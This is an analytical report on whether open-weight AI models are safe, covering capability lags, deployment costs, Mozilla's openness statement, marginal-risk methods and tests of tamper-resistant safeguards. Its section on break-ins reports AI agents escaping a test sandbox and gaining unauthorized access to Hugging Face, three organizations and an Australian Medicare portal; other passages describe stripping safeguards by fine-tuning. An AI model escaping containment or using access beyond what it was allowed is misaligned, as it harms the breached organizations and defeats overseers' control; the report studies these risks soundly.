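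*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models in time. Raschka took the best open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index and looked up when a public closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Fable 5.2 scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

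The research group Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general ability. It found longer lags on narrower tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photos.

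Timing explains some of the disagreement. When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, Raschka's measure was 64 days. It grew to 93 because 29 days passed without a better open model. It would also be larger if it counted unreleased closed models.

The choice of test matters more. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or accidentally train on its questions, so the private figure is probably a better guide to how a model will do on a company's own work, which it hasn't seen before. Arena has a related weakness, as Stanford HAI cites research showing that training on more Arena-style data can raise a model's scores on tests derived from Arena.

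Averages also hide large differences between tasks. Mozilla's September edition reports that on a test of finding several facts in a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 percent. Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 rating points on expert professional work, equivalent to winning about 63 percent of comparisons under the chess rating formula. K3 ranked first in website coding.

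Most of these comparisons use the largest open models, which few organizations can host. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one GPU is 23 points below. For a law firm with a single machine in its office, that 23-point gap matters much more than the 3 percent.

### From experiment to production

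In an interview with Turing Post early in 2026, Krikorian said he couldn't honestly advise small companies to experiment with open models, because OpenAI's API is so much easier to use. He thinks companies should consider open models once they know what they are building and want to put it into production or cut its cost. Teams at Mozilla were still using OpenAI's API and Claude Code.

His example was Pinterest, which had reported saving $10 million by moving from closed providers to open models. Krikorian inferred that the company had finished experimenting, so it knew which models worked and how much hardware to provide. This fits the break-even formula, since a company with steady, predictable traffic can keep its chips busy. But he gave no figures for Pinterest's traffic, its total bill or what it spent on engineers, so another company can't tell from the $10 million whether it would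 save anything. Pinterest also has many machine-learning engineers, as his interviewer pointed out.

Mozilla's survey shows that open models are also difficult to put into production. Among developers using open models, 51 percent had put them into production, compared with 63 percent for closed models. The rate for closed models rose from 54 percent at small companies to 73 percent at large ones, but the rate for open models rose only from 53 to 57 percent. Mozilla blames immature tools and support, which a bigger budget doesn't easily fix.

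Krikorian argues that the maturity of the application matters more than the size of the company or the bill. That is right about when to start considering a switch, but switching saves money only if usage is high enough. A finished, stable product that uses 100 million tokens a month costs $400 a month on Sol, and the half-time engineer alone would cost 25 times as much.

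## Whether releasing model weights makes AI safer

### The statement Draief signed

In the fall of 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, Draief signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, a public letter arguing that openness makes AI safer. Some governments and large AI labs at the summit had focused on existential risks and were proposing limits on open-source AI, according to *Open source AI safety for everyone*, a page from ROOST, a nonprofit that builds safety tools. Mozilla's letter took the opposite position and collected 1,821 signatures. Draief is listed 24th, without an employer, although he was running Mozilla.ai at the time.

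The signatories concede that malicious people can abuse openly available models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, but say proprietary technology has the same problems. They argue that public access and scrutiny have repeatedly made technology safer. They reject the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection against "society-scale harm", and warn that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power. They want more independent research, better tools for regulators and lower barriers for new companies.

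The letter is about a page long and gives no examples of scrutiny making a technology safer. It also argues against an easily disputed claim, that proprietary control is the only path to safety. Someone can reject that claim and still want to keep a few dangerous models closed.

The signatories include Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of Mistral, whose companies were releasing open-weight models and stood to gain from looser rules. Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, who are known for exposing the harm that AI systems do, also signed, as did the French digital minister and the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. The signatories say they hold different views on how developers should manage and release open-source AI. They could agree partly because they left out that question, which is the hardest one.

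In their Fortune article, Draief and Surman listed bias, convincing lies and monopoly among the harms of AI. Critics of open weights worry more that models will help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Both lists include misinformation, but the critics think open weights make it worse, because nobody can limit how much a person produces on their own hardware.

Draief does not appear to have said anything publicly about catastrophic misuse or about people losing control of AI systems. His signature on the letter doesn't show what he thinks of those risks, since people with quite different views of them could sign it. Mozilla took a position a few months later, when Surman and colleagues described its camp as "AI realists", dedicated to solving present-day harms. They claimed that openness would mitigate "both everyday and catastrophic risks", but did not explain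 how it would mitigate the catastrophic ones.

### After a release goes wrong

Suppose a company discovers, a month after launching a model, that it gives real help to people planning cyberattacks. If the model is closed, the company can block the requests, shut down accounts, search its records for earlier misuse and, if necessary, withdraw the model. If the weights are public, the company can publish a corrected version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one. But it can't see who has a copy, and attackers have no reason to switch to the corrected version.

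Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) pointed out early on, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, that a release can't be undone, that people can get around the developer's safeguards, and that they can train the model further to make it more dangerous. Safety tests on the original model therefore don't guarantee much about the versions people will run.

They also explain why the record of open-source software is a weak guide to AI. When someone finds a bug in ordinary software, a programmer can often fix it, and users have good reason to update. Flaws in a model take more work to find, and the fixes are often neither simple nor reliable. The Joint Statement's appeal to history therefore needs evidence from AI itself. Draief's fellow witness told the Lords about facial recognition models whose bias academics documented but nobody repaired, which counts against the statement's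 argument.

Harris (2023), who had worked at Meta, writes in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* that other people soon published an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 2 model. One of his students installed it on a laptop in 15 minutes, and it answered questions about bombs and mass killing. Another model, trained to produce hate speech, had more than 1,500 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, and other sites still offered it.

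Harris wanted governments to pause all new open-weight releases until developers met safety requirements. Under his criteria, any model that cost more than $100,000 to train would count as higher risk. Draief told the Lords he feared that only a few companies might be able to afford testing, and rules based on such a low threshold could have that effect. But Harris also supported open-source software, and concluded that nearly all the rules he wanted should apply to closed models too. Mozilla included his concerns on its own podcast, alongside people who favor openness.

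Seger and colleagues thought the models of 2023 arguably did not yet pose the most extreme risks, but expected that some future models would be too dangerous to release, at least at first. In the meantime, developers could release models in stages, or give researchers and auditors special access without publishing the weights.

Their main points have since become widely accepted. The more than 100 independent experts who contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) agree that nobody can recall released weights, that safeguards on them are much easier to remove, and that misuse is harder to monitor. They add that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A hosting site that takes a model down can stop many casual users, but motivated people can still find a copy.

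Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for the safety organization Concordia AI and for Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models. They want developers of open-weight models to set more conservative triggers for safety testing before release, because developers can't count on access controls or monitoring afterward. They also note that the largest models need so much hardware and expertise that well-resourced attackers are the main concern.

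### Harm compared with what

Defenders of open weights reply that critics should count only the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do without it, which researchers call its marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a six-step method for assessing this risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a Mozilla and Columbia University meeting, summarizes the steps.

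Take the worry that criminals will use an open model to write fraudulent emails. An analyst would:

1. Specify the threat, including who would send the emails, to whom and with what model.
2. Estimate how much of this fraud happens without open models.
3. List existing defenses, such as spam filters and banks' security checks.
4. Look for evidence that the open model would let criminals defraud more people.
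5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the extra fraud.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

If criminals can already write convincing emails, and most fail at the bank's security check, the marginal risk could be small. Harris's laptop example doesn't establish the marginal risk, because he doesn't say whether the student could have found the same information with a search engine, or whether the answers, which he called "not fully coherent", would have worked.

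But Kapoor and colleagues found only that existing research was insufficient to characterize the marginal risk of open models, compared with older technologies, for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They did not show that open models are safe. Their finding also dates from early 2024, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that if every developer compares its new model with the best open model already available, each release may look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. If each release raises the chance of a successful attack by a tenth, for example, the chance after ten releases is about 2.6 times what it was at the start. A developer could reduce this problem by also comparing its model with a fixed baseline.

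Another argument against the value of keeping control is that a closed lab can revoke access only for its own customers. Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian makes it in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), replying to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". Krikorian adds that the people Amodei feared were never customers. Meanwhile, Hugging Face hosts two million open models, and most of the labs releasing the strongest ones are outside the US government's reach.

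Krikorian is right that Anthropic can't do anything about a copy of Kimi. But if a dangerous model exists only behind an API, attackers have to become customers, steal the weights or wait for someone else to build an equivalent. His argument is therefore strong against suppressing models that are already public, but much weaker as a reason to publish the next one. He also hints that the safety arguments are self-interested, noting that the loudest ones came when cheap models were moving competition to the software around them. But Amodei's testimony was already three years old by then, and Harris traces OpenAI's decision to withhold its weights to 2019.

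### Scrutiny, defense and power

Open weights let outsiders study a model's internals. Seger and colleagues propose letting selected researchers do this while the weights stay private. That could provide much of the same scrutiny at less risk, but the developer would choose who gets access and could withdraw it.

Defenders can use open models too. A hospital's security team can run one on its own network to look for vulnerabilities, without telling an outside company where its systems are weak. In Artifacts' *Open it up*, a summer 2026 interview, Krikorian said a ban would not stop bad actors and would leave much of the internet with no experience of the technology "until a breach happens". He would rather people build guardrails together, and cited a Mozilla.ai library that combines filters from different suppliers. Such filters help a developer who wants a safe product, but an attacker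 can leave them out.

Another danger is leaving the most capable AI with a few companies and governments. Surman considers control of AI infrastructure one of the most important questions, and in March 2024 Mozilla (2024) joined a letter urging the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" about regulating the publication of open models. Seger and colleagues take this concern seriously but suggest democratic oversight of AI development as another way to spread control.

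Concentrated power and catastrophic misuse are hard to weigh against each other because nobody has good estimates of either. Oversight can fail if the overseers side with the company, and a government can abuse a model that only it and a few labs control. People who think these failures are more likely than a catastrophic attack by outsiders will accept more risk from open weights. Draief and Surman's early warnings about monopoly suggest some sympathy with that view, but Draief never said how much misuse he would accept to avoid concentration.

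Mozilla later tried to turn the general claim about openness and safety into a research program. On November 19, 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University held the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety in San Francisco with more than 45 experts. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* lists participants from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, universities and civil society, but does not list Draief.

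They agreed on a research agenda with five tracks:

- Broadening definitions of harm, including to AI's use in warfare and public benefits systems.
- Making safety tools and tests for open models easier to find and use.
- Improving the classifiers that detect harmful content, especially in languages other than English.
- Working out how to limit and supervise AI agents, which act in the world as well as writing text.
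- Giving affected communities more say in how developers build and test systems.

These would help organizations that want to use open models responsibly. For example, participants noted that agents can take a series of actions that each look harmless but together cause damage, which an ordinary content filter could miss. The meeting also helped shape ROOST's priorities. But the published agenda has no track on deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release or on making safeguards withstand deliberate tampering, which are the critics' main concerns.

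### Can safeguards survive a release?

One way to protect an open model is to keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They tested whether further training on up to 300 million tokens of such material would restore the missing knowledge, and the filtered models resisted about ten times better than models whose safeguards were added after training. One of the researchers, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, had signed the Joint Statement, so at least some advocates of openness were working on the problem critics had raised.

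A filtered model could still use the dangerous information if someone gave it that information, for instance through a search tool. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards, and a larger model might work out more of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues saw no damage to unrelated abilities, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that filtering may also remove useful knowledge.

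Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro is less encouraging. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, but its predecessor had scored 33 percent. Filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain the new model would otherwise have made.

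Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix a bug in software has much of the skill needed to exploit one. Moonshot could have filtered more aggressively, but that would probably have made the model worse at coding and cyberdefense. The 81 percent figure applies to the model as Moonshot trained it, so it doesn't show how much hacking skill someone could add back.

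OpenAI tried to answer that sort of question before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how its researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They gave it web browsing for the biology work, which covers part of the gap that O'Brien and colleagues found. The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" risk level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier.

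This is the most useful of these tests for deciding whether to release a model, because it examines how an attacker might modify the weights and compares the result with existing models. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and attackers could later combine the same weights with better tools. The result also applies only to gpt-oss, and open models have improved a great deal since.

### Break-ins by closed labs' agents

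Some of the most alarming AI incidents of 2026 involved closed models run by their own developers. According to Artifacts, during a safety test an OpenAI agent escaped from a sandbox, a restricted environment for testing software, and breached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorized access to the live systems of three organizations. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government was not told until September.

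These incidents support the Joint Statement's claim that proprietary technology also causes harm. Keeping the weights private didn't stop the agents from breaking in, and the Medicare case shows that outsiders may learn about a closed lab's failure months later. The incidents also have little to do with the usual argument against open weights, which mostly concerns people misusing a model or stripping its safeguards.

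The reported incidents don't show that publishing the weights would have been safer. The developers could at least restrict their own agents and investigate what had happened. If they had released the models, other people could have run the same agents without telling anyone. The number of incidents also doesn't prove that closed models are more dangerous, because closed labs run the most capable agents and nobody monitors every copy of an open model.

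Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release increases the risk of loss of control more than proprietary release does, and they left that risk out of their framework for now. This is a reasonable reading of thin evidence, though Z.AI has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

The Hugging Face breach prompted Nvidia, Mozilla and others to form the Open Secure AI Alliance to share defensive tools. Krikorian, who advocates openness at Mozilla, told Artifacts he was sad that it had taken "a major breach and a major model drop" to force the discussion. The model was Kimi K3, so even he saw a powerful open release as part of why people felt less secure.

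### Using an open model and releasing a new one

Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available to everyone, including criminals, when it published the weights. Another company using the model for customer service adds almost nothing to the risk of a cyberattack, so the critics' arguments about irreversible release give that company little reason to choose a closed model instead.

The company does take on safety work that a closed provider would otherwise do. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, even when the data are harmless. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes should therefore repeat the safety tests afterward.

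A developer about to release a more dangerous model has a much harder decision, because the consequences fall on people who have no say in it. It should test what skilled attackers could turn the model into, as OpenAI did, and allow for better tools in the future. If the result is worrying, it can delay releasing the weights while defenders prepare, but it can't make them private again once they are released.

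Customers who adopt open models give developers a reason to release more of them. But many of the benefits Draief wanted, such as wider choice for British businesses and easier inspection, don't require every new model to be open. For example, a law firm summarizing contracts doesn't need a model that can hack. The conflict between openness and safety is sharper for companies that want the best open model for programming, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score suggests that developers can't yet separate programming skill from hacking skill.
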